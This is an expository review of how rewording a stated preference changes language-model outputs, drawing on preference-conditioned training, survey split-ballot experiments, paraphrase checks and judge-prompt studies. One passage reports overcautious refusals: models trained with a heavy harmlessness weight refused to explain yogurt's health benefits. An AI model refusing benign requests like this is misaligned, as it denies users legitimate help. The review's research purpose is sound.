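# How the wording of a stated preference changes what an AI model does

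## Models that act on a stated preference

A preference-conditioned model is a language model that receives a request along with a person's preference in plain language, and that should produce an output to suit both. Most chat assistants work this way. A user who writes "I prefer short answers" expects brevity from then on. A user who writes "Please don't give me long answers" expects nearly the same treatment, though this wording also allows answers of medium length. Whether assistants treat the two alike, and to what extent, is an empirical question that researchers have mostly studied indirectly, through experiments on related kinds of text.

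A language model assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and software draws one of them, so the same input can lead to different outputs. A preference-conditioned model is therefore a distribution, π(y | x, p), which is the probability of each output y given the request x and the preference statement p. The preference statement is the text that tells the model what someone wants.

Replacing p with another statement, p′, can change the distribution for two reasons. If p′ expresses a different preference, the distribution should change, and the size of the change is the model's responsiveness. If p′ expresses the same preference in other words, any difference between π(y | x, p) and π(y | x, p′) is a wording effect. The notation doesn't define when two statements express the same preference, so people have to judge, and they can disagree. A small wording effect alone doesn't show that a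 model acts on the preference, since a model that ignored p would have no wording effect.

Misreading a preference matters more with personal agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. OpenAI opened its Dots agents to $20-a-month ChatGPT subscribers on December 2, 2026. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they can watch for apartments that fit the user's budget and preferences. US subscribers can approve purchases first, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026), but an approval step is more likely to catch a wrong purchase than a suitable apartment the agent left off its list.

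### Where the preference enters

The simplest place to state a preference is in the chat itself. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 preferences, each paired with a later question that a generic answer would get wrong. For instance, a user mentions disliking jazz and, some turns later, asks what to do in New Orleans. The models tested are long out of date, but one result is still useful. When ten unrelated turns separated the preference from the question, Gemini 1.5 Pro respected the preference in 7 percent of restaurant queries. Adding a sentence that reminded it to consider what the user had said raised the figure to 91 percent. The model could already retrieve the preference from the conversation, but it usually needed a reminder to apply it.

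Users can also write a preference once and have the product attach it to every conversation. OpenAI advises users to put stable preferences, such as a concise tone, in a field called custom instructions and to use the chat for the current task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a similar account-wide field. OpenAI says personalized replies can also draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected email. Much of a stored profile may therefore not be in the user's own words, and the preference p that reaches the model may be a summary written by software.

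Whoever deploys a model can put preferences in a system message, which is text that comes before the conversation, and these may conflict with the user's preferences. In the version of Claude for government, Anthropic gives administrators' preferences priority. If the organization asks for formal English and the user asks for a casual tone, Claude answers formally. The same sentence can therefore affect the model differently depending on where it appears, so an experimenter who rewords a preference and also moves it from the chat to the system message has changed two variables at once.

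In the last route, the wording of a preference affects how a model scores responses. A reward model scores responses, usually to train another model, and an LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares responses by stated criteria. Both can take a preference as text. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as a scoring function S(P, Q, X), where P is a principle in plain language, Q is the prompt and X is a candidate response. A customer service chatbot may need short answers and a research assistant detailed ones, so changing the principle should reverse the ranking of a short response and a detailed one. If the scores are used to train another model, the wording can also affect the answers that model gives to people who have never seen the principle.

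### Prompting and training

Any model that follows instructions can be given a preference in a sentence, and many products rely on this alone. Developers can also train a model specifically to follow preferences in its input. In an early example, *Controllable Preference Optimization*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small open model with special tokens, such as one that sets helpfulness to level 5. For each objective the user controlled, the training target was −|P − c|, where P is the response's estimated score and c is the requested level, so a response was penalized equally for scoring too high or too low. These tokens have no synonyms, so wording matters only when the preference is written as a sentence.

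Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write it as one. Their method, MAESTRO, dates from October 2026 and starts from numerical weights on two or three objectives, say 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness. Software turns these into the sentence "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and puts it at the front of the input. A system text follows, which describes each objective and instructs the model to favour the heavier one in a conflict, and then comes the user's question. The model generates a response. Separate reward models score it on each objective, and the training reward is the weighted sum, here

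r = 0.8 × r(harmless) + 0.2 × r(helpful).

Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward responses more likely given that prefix. After the model has trained on many different weights, changing the numbers in the sentence adjusts its responses by degrees.

Someone has to decide which weights the model should practise on. Lee and colleagues found that drawing mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness against helpfulness and badly for humour against helpfulness, where the range of trade-offs collapsed. MAESTRO therefore lets an adversary choose. In symbols, training solves

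max over θ, min over α, of E[J(w)], with w drawn from Dir(α).

The model's parameters are θ, J(w) is its expected weighted reward under weights w, and Dir(α) is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random weights that sum to one. In each round, the algorithm first shifts α toward the weights on which the current model performs worst, then updates the model on weights drawn from the new distribution.

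The trained model's answers change with the weights given to helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, it lists deer, ducks and others if all the weight is on helpfulness. At equal weights it adds advice about local laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refuses. In a harder test, Lee and colleagues took a model trained on one pair of objectives and changed only the prefix, to name a different pair. The model's responses covered four to five times the range of the base model's responses to the same prompts. They conclude that the model had learned to identify a preference stated in the prompt and act on it.

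This is strong evidence that the models respond to a stated preference, but it doesn't show whether the wording matters, because every prefix had the same form and specified how much of each quality the model should show. Lee and colleagues tried removing the system text, which somewhat reduced the range at the extremes, but they never rephrased the prefix itself. "Mostly avoid harm, but help a little" might work just as well or hardly at all. The models had also learned to treat "harmless" in the prefix as whatever the reward model used in training scored highly. On one dataset, models with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model favored such refusals, while a second harmlessness scorer penalized them.

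### The noise floor

Suppose a tester sends one question twice, once with "I prefer short answers" and once with "Please don't give me long answers," and gets 60 words back the first time and 200 the second. The wording may not have caused the difference, because the software draws each output at random, and sending the first version twice might have produced the same gap. The noise floor is how much outputs differ when the same prompt is run again.

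A model's decisions can vary a lot between identical runs, even when the stakes are high. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases, using exactly the same text each time. The agent's decision differed in 8.7 percent of comparisons between two runs of the same case. For one patient with signs of heart damage, it recommended intensive care in one run but not in the next. Across six models, this baseline rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, and neither model size nor vendor predicted it.

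Their study concerned patients' demographic labels, but the arithmetic carries over to wording. Let a be the probability that an answer is short under the first statement and b the probability under the second. One run of each will disagree with probability

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = ½[2a(1 − a) + 2b(1 − b)] + (a − b)².

The terms in the bracket are the two noise floors, so the expected disagreement is their average plus the square of the wording effect. Suppose a = 0.8 and b = 0.7. Two runs of the first statement disagree 32 percent of the time and two runs of the second disagree 42 percent of the time, for an average of 37 percent. One run of each disagrees 38 percent of the time, so a real effect of ten percentage points adds only one point of disagreement. A single pair of runs therefore can't show whether the wording had an effect, whether or not the answer changes. To detect the effect,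 a tester needs to use repeated runs or many requests and record which wording gave the shorter answer each time.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, shrinks the noise floor but does not reliably remove it. At temperature zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues served locally stopped giving different answers when a prompt was repeated, but a vendor-hosted model's answers still varied. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three models 150 tasks that required calling a software tool correctly, and ran each task ten times at temperature zero. At most 2.7 percent of tasks switched between success and failure. They then made four small changes to the prompt that did not change the requested action, such as collapsing white space or putting labels around the request, and reported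 a spread 11 to 58 times larger.

That ratio overstates the difference, because it compares the spread of a score averaged over 150 tasks with the spread of differences on single tasks. Their figures also show how many tasks changed outcome, which is a fairer comparison. For the smallest model, two versions of the prompt disagreed on roughly 1 to 3.5 percent of tasks, whereas reruns had only ever changed one task in 150. For a larger model in the same family, they disagreed on 0.3 to 1.7 percent, close to what reruns alone could produce. Average accuracy hardly changed for any of the three models, so the changes mostly affected which tasks succeeded, and a tester who looked only at the average would have missed them.

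### How close the evidence comes

The best evidence on the two users who want short answers would come from changing only the wording of a user's preference and seeing whether the model acts differently. Few studies do this. *CURP* (2026), which introduces a method for personalizing text, comes close. Its researchers had a language model reword the profile histories of 100 users without changing the meaning, then compared each method's outputs before and after the rewording. Their own method was the most consistent, and the other methods were moderately consistent. The test was small, the researchers had a stake in the outcome, and a user's past text reveals a preference more than it states one.

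*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) varies how users express a preference, from a direct statement to a remark about a past experience. Models followed direct statements best. GPT-5's performance fell more than that of most other models as the preference became less direct, possibly because the others used the preference too little for its form to matter. These results concern users' preferences, and they reflect more than a change in wording, because a model has to work out what the user wants from a hint before it can act on it.

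Studies of principles, rubrics, personas and constraints are less directly relevant. Like a stated preference, all of these texts are meant to steer an output, but they differ in how they do it. A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a response, so the output it steers is usually a score. A persona describes someone for the model to imitate or serve, and often leaves the model to infer the preference. Unlike "I prefer short answers", a constraint such as "under 100 words" has a right answer that a program can check.

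Studies of survey answers and general prompts are the least directly relevant evidence. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asks a model which of two countries it prefers, and finds that paraphrasing the question changes the answers far less than changing the setting, for example from a news article to a Reddit post. The model is expressing preferences in that study, not following a user's. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a language model reworded 285 prompts about practical decisions, and 262 rewrites remained after two other models checked them. The paper reports that its results held up under these rewrites, but cautions that other rewordings might still have an effect. Machine-written paraphrases may also be unlike anything people type. *Say It Another Way* (2025) addresses this by basing its paraphrases on how real users write.

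This last kind of work needs the most care when applied to users' preferences. It also draws on the longest experience with the method. Since the 1940s, survey researchers have run split-ballot experiments, in which randomly chosen groups get different versions of the same question.

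## Split-ballot experiments in surveys, and how models answer the same questions

Each respondent in a split-ballot experiment answers only one version of the question, because someone who answers both may remember the first answer and try to stay consistent with it on the second. Researchers could instead compare two separate surveys, but those may differ in date, sample or earlier questions as well as in wording.

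To see why random assignment avoids these problems, let Y(A) be a respondent's answer to version A, scored 1 for "too little" and 0 for anything else. Let Y(B) be the answer the same respondent would give to version B. The wording effect is the average of Y(A) − Y(B) over the population. Nobody can observe both values for one person. But if chance picks the version, the people who get A differ from the people who get B only by luck, whether in age, politics or mood, so

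average answer in group A − average answer in group B

estimates the wording effect. Luck matters less as the groups grow, and its likely size is easy to calculate. The difference is a net figure, though. If a new wording pushed a fifth of respondents from yes to no and another fifth from no to yes, the averages would match and the experiment would show nothing.

### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

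The General Social Survey of American adults regularly includes questions on whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. In 1985, interviewers called one of these problems "welfare" for some respondents and "assistance to the poor" for others. Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, reports that 19.3 percent of the "welfare" group thought the country spent too little, against 64.7 percent of the other group. With more than 700 people in each group, chance could explain only four or five points of that 45-point gap.

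Rasinski (1988), in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, analysed data from the next year that showed the gap again, at 62.8 percent against 23.1. Over the years of the survey, the word "welfare" has raised the share of people answering "too much" by some 30 to 50 points, according to *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017).

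Smith also gathered results from other polling organizations, going back to 1968. On average, support for doing more was 39 points higher for the poor than for welfare. That average combines different designs, because some of the surveys included both terms in one list. In one of these, 51 percent favoured more for the poor and 11.5 percent favoured more for welfare, with 951 answers for each term, apparently from the same 951 people. This is weaker evidence about wording than a split ballot, but it shows that these respondents didn't bring their answers into line even when they had a chance to notice the overlap between the terms.

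A more recent experiment found no significant difference between "government welfare" and "government assistance". In June 2024 YouGov surveyed 1,105 American adults online, using the first term for half of them and the second for the other half. The questions covered whether recipients have jobs, how many claim fraudulently, how efficiently the programs run, and whether each of 25 groups gets too much or too little. With about 550 people per wording, the survey could have missed an effect of about six points, but not one close to 45.

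The two results are compatible, because YouGov changed less of the wording. "Government assistance" still describes a government program, while "assistance to the poor" names the people who need help. Many of YouGov's questions also named the recipients whichever word they used, and 56 percent of respondents, across both versions, thought poor people got too little. So the mention of the poor may have affected answers more in 1985 than the absence of the word "welfare". Attitudes may also have shifted in the four decades since, and because YouGov didn't repeat the original question, its data can't separate the two explanations.

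The welfare gap is also far from typical, and people who know only that example will overestimate how much wording matters in general. The same General Social Survey experiments varied the names of four other issues. Over three years, the changes had a consistent effect for crime and drug addiction but not for defense or foreign aid. In 1984, 69.3 percent of respondents asked about "halting the rising crime rate" thought the country spent too little on it, compared with 56.5 percent of those asked about "law enforcement".

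### How a question becomes an answer

Rasinski, drawing on work with Tourangeau, divides answering a survey question into four stages, and wording can affect any of them. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, forms a judgment, and reports it in the form the interviewer wants.

Respondents can interpret the same wording differently. In earlier research on confidence in institutions, Smith found that respondents took "confidence" to mean trust, capability, concern for the common good, or following the respondent's own interests. Two people with the same opinion of the army could therefore answer differently. A wording that favoured one of these senses would change the answers even if nobody's opinion had changed.

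Rasinski uses the welfare result as an example of retrieval. "Welfare" may call up stories of mismanaged programs and undeserving recipients, while "the poor" may call up people in real need. People then use those memories to form a judgment, and the wording can also affect the standard they apply. In 1985, 45.7 percent of respondents thought the country spent too little on "solving the problems of the big cities", but only 20.8 percent thought so of "assistance to big cities". People may judge the spending by its hoped-for result when the question mentions "solving" problems, and by whether cities deserve the money when it mentions only "assistance".

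When respondents report a judgment, they have to fit it to the available answers. Someone mildly opposed to a type of speech may say no to forbidding it and also no to allowing it, because "forbid" sounds more drastic than "not allow".

The answers alone don't show which stage the wording affected. Rasinski admitted that his evidence about people's thoughts was indirect, and suggested asking respondents afterwards what had come to mind.

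### Weak opinions and strong ones

Survey researchers long assumed that wording mostly sways people without firm views. This is plausible because strong opinions come to mind easily, are hard to change, and tend to be extreme, so a slight shift in what "forbid" seems to mean shouldn't matter to someone who is passionately for or against.

Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, tested whether people with stronger opinions are less affected by how a question is asked. They used 27 experiments in national telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. In each experiment, random halves of the respondents got versions of a question that differed in wording, in form, or in the order of questions or answers. Everyone then answered a follow-up about how strongly they felt, how important the issue was to them, or how certain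 they were. The change had a statistically significant effect on the answers in 23 of the 27 experiments, but strength of opinion did not reliably predict who was affected.

Krosnick and Schuman compared groups by odds instead of percentage points because a share close to zero or 100 percent has less room to move. In percentage points, some of their results seem to support the old view. One experiment reversed the order of two predictions about American oil supplies. This raised the share expecting the oil to run out from 28.7 to 47.0 percent among people who were not very certain, and from 7.8 to 16.7 percent among the very certain. The uncertain group moved twice as far in percentage points, but the odds of that answer rose by about the same factor in both groups, 2.2 among the uncertain and 2.4 among the certain.

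A 1979 experiment on abortion found a significantly larger effect among people who were less sure of their position, but three repeats failed to confirm it. Weak opinions sometimes move further in percentage points, but the strength of an opinion seems to be a poor guide to who will be affected. A single follow-up question is a rough measure of how firmly someone holds a view, so a better measure might still show a connection between firmness and the size of the effect.

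Rasinski's data also count against the idea that people with little schooling are the most easily swayed by wording. In 1984, answers to the two versions of the question about spending on cities differed by 33 points among people who had been to college and by 19 points among those who had not finished high school. Education may help people notice that "assistance to big cities" and "solving the problems of the big cities" are slightly different proposals.

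### Error, or a different question

Survey researchers have read wording effects in two ways. On one reading, a person has a fixed attitude and the wording pushes the answer away from it:

answer = attitude + push from the wording + noise.

The push is an error. A researcher can reduce it by using several wordings and averaging, as long as the pushes roughly cancel.

The other reading is that "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" mean different things, and people respond correctly to each. In that case, 19.3 and 64.7 percent are both accurate, and their average, 42 percent, doesn't measure support for any one thing. Averaging in more wordings wouldn't help, because each would be a different question.

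To tell which reading fits, Smith compared how answers to the two versions related to people's other opinions. If "welfare" simply pushed everyone's answer down, those relationships should be much the same for both versions. This held for racial attitudes, which were about as closely tied to answers about the poor as to answers about welfare. In 1985 the average correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.246 for the poor and 0.254 for welfare. Race may have affected both answers, but it could not explain the gap between them, contrary to the common explanation that "welfare" was a code word for Black Americans.

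The relationship with views on taxes, however, depended on the wording. In 1984 people who opposed more spending on welfare were more likely to think their own taxes were too high, while people who opposed more assistance to the poor were slightly less likely to think so. If the wording only shifted answers in one direction, it wouldn't have reversed the relationship. Smith inferred that "welfare" brings to mind the cost of public programs, and probably waste and fraud, as well as the needs of the poor.

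The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. The survey had no question on government waste, so Smith used answers about taxes and general feelings of alienation as substitutes. The link between answers on taxes and welfare was significant in four of the six surveys Smith checked, but it was missing in 1985. The evidence does show that two phrases a dictionary might treat as near-equivalents can lead people to consider different things when they answer.

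When a model responds differently to "I prefer short answers" and "Please don't give me long answers", the difference can be interpreted in the same ways. A medium-length answer satisfies the second request but not the first, so a tester who counts every difference as an error is wrongly assuming that the two mean the same thing.

### Language models as respondents

In 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine language models for five biases known from surveys of people, using 2,578 pairs of original and reworded questions. One was acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Another was opinion floating, in which people who would have chosen "don't know" choose the middle of the scale when that option is missing. The other three were the effects of changing the order of answers, offering a middle option, and asking whether to "forbid" something rather than "allow"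 it.

A model whose answers shift with wording as people's do might have learned a human habit, or it might just be unstable. To tell which, Tjuatja and colleagues also tested three typo-like changes that don't affect people's answers. None of the models consistently matched people, and all of them reacted to the typo-like changes. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the study also found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a raw language model to be an assistant, made models less sensitive to the changes that bias people and more sensitive to the typos. Those models are several generations old, so the study's lasting contribution is its use of typo-like changes as a control.

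*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) extended the design to paraphrases. The researchers used a model to paraphrase 62 questions from the World Values Survey and checked the results by hand. Nine models from 2024 or earlier then answered each version 25 times. Larger models' answers changed less, but paraphrasing changed some answers in all nine. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, reports how often answers stayed the same. After a paraphrase, Llama 3.3 70B gave exactly the same distribution of answers on 66 percent of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro on 55 percent, and the smallest model on 2 percent.

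These figures probably overstate the effect of wording, because the test counts any change in the tally of 25 answers. Suppose a model chooses one option nine times in ten and another option the rest of the time. Two batches of 25 runs with the same prompt would then give the same tally only about one time in five. Rupprecht and colleagues measured run-to-run variation separately and found it highest in small models, but they did not subtract it. Some of the smallest model's apparent sensitivity to paraphrase is therefore likely run-to-run variation.

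Their comparison with people also has a gap, because they assumed that synonyms and paraphrases leave human answers unchanged and did not survey anyone to check. That assumption is safe for typos, but the welfare experiment gives direct reason to doubt it for synonyms, since a careful editor might accept "assistance to the poor" in place of "welfare". A model whose answer changes when a synonym replaces a word may be doing what a person would do.

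Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, surveyed people as well as models and looked for the opposite fault, answers that change too little when the meaning changes. They took 30 short descriptions of moral or immoral acts and greatly altered their meaning by changing a few words, sometimes a single letter. They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the altered descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets.

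One item described a man cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him", and the reworded version changed this to "to shave him". The average human rating rose from −2.94 to +0.48, while GPT-4o mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. Another item described a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners, and the reworded version changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully". People's ratings went from approval to disapproval, while the model's hardly moved. Over all 30 items, the average shift was 2.20 points for people and 0.42 for GPT-4o mini. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings shifted by 1.18 points, and a version of it trained on the results of psychology experiments did little better, at 1.25.

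The altered sentences were deliberately odd, and a model could have mistaken some of the changes for typos, although the instructions warned that they were not errors. The task is hard because a one-letter change can be a typo or can alter the meaning. A good reader should ignore the change from "tell" to "zell" in Rupprecht and colleagues' typo test, but should completely change the rating when "shame" becomes "shave". The amount of text changed is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's answer should change.

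The models in these two studies are all out of date, and there is little evidence on current ones. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, from July 2026, covers yes-or-no questions about what follows from statements of probability. Recent models, including ones trained to reason at length, still leaned heavily towards one answer whatever the question, some towards yes and others towards no. The same paper describes a 2025 study by Braun that used 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts, with phrasings such as "do you agree" and "don't you agree". In English the models leaned towards no, whereas people lean towards agreement. Survey researchers can often predict which way acquiescence will push their respondents, but anyone testing a model has to measure the direction for that model.

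The order of the answer options also affects how models respond. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved a small model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale's length.

Models do better when asked to predict an experiment's result. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), earlier work found that simulations with language models forecast the effects in survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. This is consistent with the results above, because a model may have learned from its training text that Americans dislike the word "welfare", and so predict the gap correctly, without its own answers shifting the same way when the word changes.

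A model's survey answers may also be a poor guide to what it does. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, asked models value questions, such as how important family is, and then had them rate possible actions in related situations. In one, a character's spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the couple's home, and the character can agree or propose assisted living nearby. The models' stated values were only weakly related to the actions they favoured. Changing the prompt style or the option labels also changed the stated values. So knowing how wording affects a model's survey answers would not be enough to establish how it affects the model's actions.

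### Where the comparison with surveys fails

In a survey, the researcher varies the question and sees how it affects respondents' reports of their own opinions. With a preference-conditioned model, the text that varies is itself the report. A user who writes "I prefer short answers" has already consulted memory, made a judgment and put it into words. The model then acts on the user's report instead of reporting an attitude of its own.

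This changes what counts as an error, because the user's preference takes the place of the fixed attitude in the survey equation. That preference lies outside the model, so a tester can't find it by questioning the model in more ways. The idea of attitude strength also doesn't apply neatly to models. A mild request may fail to overcome a model's habit of writing long answers, but that reflects the model's defaults, not how firmly anyone holds a view.

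Researchers who want models to stand in for survey respondents hope to see human biases, since a model that didn't react to the word "welfare" would simulate the public badly. But a user who wants short answers isn't helped by a model that agrees too readily or favours the last option in a list, even if people do the same. For that user, a more useful benchmark would be how people act on someone else's preference when its wording changes, which split-ballot surveys of people's own opinions don't measure. Schröder and colleagues come closer to measuring it, because their participants and models judged the same descriptions of somebody else.

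Random assignment isolates the effect of a wording by separating it from the people who would normally use it. In ordinary use, people choose their own words, and the choice may reflect their circumstances. Someone who writes "Please don't give me long answers" may have just read several, so a model that becomes especially brief in response could be using real information about that user. An experiment can establish that the wording changed the output, but whether the change was a mistake depends partly on which users tend to choose each wording.

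Models are easier to study than people in one respect. Someone who has answered version A can't answer version B as if they had never seen A, but a tester can give a model each version in a separate, fresh conversation. With the same request and any memory feature switched off, the tester can sample both Y(A) and Y(B) for a single case. This removes the differences between respondents that survey researchers need hundreds of people to average out, and leaves only the noise floor.

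## Rewording a preference without changing its meaning

Giving a model each wording in a fresh conversation allows a clean comparison, but a difference in output counts as a wording effect only if both wordings express the same preference. A rule for deciding whether they do could require that they have the same literal content, that they have the same implications in context, or that the same outputs would satisfy both.

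### When two statements express the same preference

If two wordings must have the same literal content to count as the same preference, "I prefer short answers" matches "Short answers are what I prefer" and little else. "Can you keep your answers short?" doesn't match, because it is literally a question about what the model can do, although almost everyone would read it as the same request.

A rule based on implications handles that case, since a reasonable reader draws the same conclusion from both sentences. But readers also draw conclusions about the writer. "Kindly keep your responses brief" suggests someone in an office, and "keep it short ok" suggests someone typing on a phone. Under this rule, the two requests would have different meanings, and hardly any two wordings would mean the same thing.

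The remaining rule depends only on which outputs would satisfy the person. Let A(p, x) be the set of outputs to request x that someone stating preference p would accept. Then p and p′ express the same preference, over a given set of requests, if

A(p, x) = A(p′, x) for every request x in the set.

This is the best working criterion for testing models, because testers can observe outputs and those outputs affect the user.

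"Short answers", "concise answers" and "no padding" express different preferences when a user asks how a mortgage works. A 60-word reply that opens by praising the question is short but padded, while a 700-word reply in which every sentence adds something is long but has no padding. Whether the longer reply is concise depends on the reader, since "concise" can mean brief or no longer than the content requires. The differences almost disappear when the user asks for the capital of Australia, because "Canberra" satisfies all three preferences and a 200-word reply satisfies none. A tester who wants to treat the phrases as paraphrases could use only questions with brief, complete answers.

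The criterion also separates harmless wording effects from harmful ones. If a formal request for brevity produces 50 formal words and a casual one produces 55 casual words, the wording has changed the output, but this user would accept either. A rewording is harmful only when it pushes outputs outside the set the user would accept. Using a set is a simplification, because people like some acceptable answers better than others, and two people who both ask for short answers may draw the line at different lengths.

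### Making and checking a paraphrase

Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases, then check them automatically. A common check uses an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, then measures how close the vectors are. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) found in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* that this closeness is a poor guide to whether two statements express the same preference.

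Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each of a set of opinions from online deliberations twice. One rewrite kept the stance but changed the words, while the other kept most of the words but reversed the stance. For a statement that something "should be legal" and that religion has no place in politics, an embedding model gave the reversed version a similarity to the original of 0.87 and the faithful rewording 0.82. Across 875 such cases, four embedding models placed the faithful rewording closer to the original in 48, 27, 8 and 6 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

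Blair and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the score. When a model compares a faithful rewording with a reversed one, the gap between their similarity scores is

gap = difference in stance + difference in everything else,

where "everything else" includes topic, vocabulary and style, and both parts count equally. In ordinary text people who share a view often share its vocabulary, so the fault stays hidden, and the same four models did better than chance on real opinions. A paraphrase test brings it out, because a good paraphrase keeps the stance and changes the vocabulary. A similarity filter might pass "I prefer long answers" as a paraphrase of "I prefer short answers" and reject "Keep it brief".

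*Say It Another Way* describes AUGMENT, a method that makes one kind of change to a sentence at a time. It can change a preposition, swap in a synonym, switch between active and passive voice, or rewrite the sentence in a formal style or in African American English. Software then checks that the rewrite made only the requested change, stayed close to the original meaning, and sounds natural. To test these checks, three people labelled 4,452 rewrites. Among those that passed the software's checks, they accepted 93 percent of the formal rewrites, 67 percent of the synonym rewrites, and 43 percent of the changes of voice. The annotators barely agreed on the synonym rewrites, mostly because they disagreed about what sounded natural.

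The researchers used AUGMENT to reword questions from two standard tests, one of social bias and one of general knowledge, and gave them to nine small models. Overall accuracy never changed by more than 4 percent, but some types of rewording had larger effects in particular subjects. For Gemma 3 12B, changing the voice cut accuracy in abstract algebra by nearly 12 percent, while synonyms raised it in econometrics by 5.6 percent. The algebra result needs caution because changes of voice went wrong more often than any other type of rewrite, and some may have damaged the question. The averages probably understate the effect, because the researchers kept the original sentence whenever no rewrite passed the filter. Since these test questions have right answers, the numbers are less applicable to preferences than the method is.

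Language models can also judge whether two wordings are equivalent. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, the two judges accepted 262 of 285 rewrites and rejected about one in twelve, which gives some idea of how often an unchecked machine paraphrase changes the meaning. Unlike a similarity score, a judge can compare the preferences that two texts express, though two models may miss the same differences. The most direct check would be to show people a few answers and ask which ones satisfy each wording.

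### Cousin prompts

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on "cousin prompts", which express similar intentions with small differences. The cousins are based on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. One prompt asks for a blog post about sleep "with at least 400 words". One type of cousin rewords the prompt but keeps the requirement. Another adds an unrelated request, in this case about paragraph breaks. A third changes the requirement, in this case to "around 450 words". Only the first type is a paraphrase under the acceptable-outputs criterion.

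Their benchmark, IFEval++, groups ten related prompts for each of the 541 cases. The measure, reliable@k, is strict:

reliable@k = 1 if the model passes all k prompts in the group, and 0 if it fails any.

The average over cases is the share of requests that a model handles however they are worded. GPT-5 was the most reliable of 46 models. It scored 95.9 percent on the original prompts and about 78 percent on reliable@10, a relative drop of 18.3 percent. The smallest Qwen3 model had a relative drop of 61.8 percent. The two measures also rank models differently. Gemma 3 27B was 17th on the original benchmark and 7th on reliability.

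Some drop is inevitable because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 failed each prompt independently 4.1 percent of the time, it would pass all ten only 0.959¹⁰, or 66 percent, of the time. It did better than that, presumably because its failures clustered on the same difficult cases. To isolate the effect of changing the prompt, a tester would run the original ten times and measure how much further the score falls with ten cousin prompts.

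A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing a wording effect. The researchers varied the word limit in 48 prompts in steps of ten and found that Qwen3-8B could pass at one limit and fail at the next, for example when "at most 600" became "at most 610". This does change the preference, but any answer that satisfies the lower limit also satisfies the higher one, so the change in meaning doesn't explain why the model starts failing.

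### Rewordings that change the output

An LLM judge applies someone else's criteria, so rewording its instructions is similar to rewording a preference. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took judge prompts from earlier work, had a language model write four rewordings of each, and gave all five versions to five models. The models scored conversations, factual answers, summaries and other texts from 12 datasets. The researchers set the temperature close to zero to limit random variation between runs.

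The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 when verdicts always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when they repeated an identical prompt. Across rewordings, it fell to 0.40 on average according to the paper's table of results, and to 0.24 according to its text.

Ten human annotators also rated 650 items using the reworded instructions, and agreed at 0.80. In earlier work cited in the paper, rewording annotators' guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72. These results come close to showing how people act on someone else's instructions when the wording changes, which split-ballot surveys can't show. Rewording affects people a little, but much less than it affected these models.

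But some of the shift may be legitimate. Annotators who compared the prompts gave them an average of 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task, which is high but leaves room for real differences. In one pair, the original prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and the rewording asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a judge could correctly give different verdicts under the two prompts.

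At a temperature of 0.7, repeated verdicts from the identical prompt agreed at only 0.39. Running a judge twice on the same prompt with ordinary sampling might therefore produce as much variation as rewording the prompt did at near-zero temperature.

Rewording the judge's prompt could also change which model ranked first. When Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four models on factual question answering, rank positions changed in 43 percent of comparisons between prompts, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. The ranking never changed on one set of everyday conversations.

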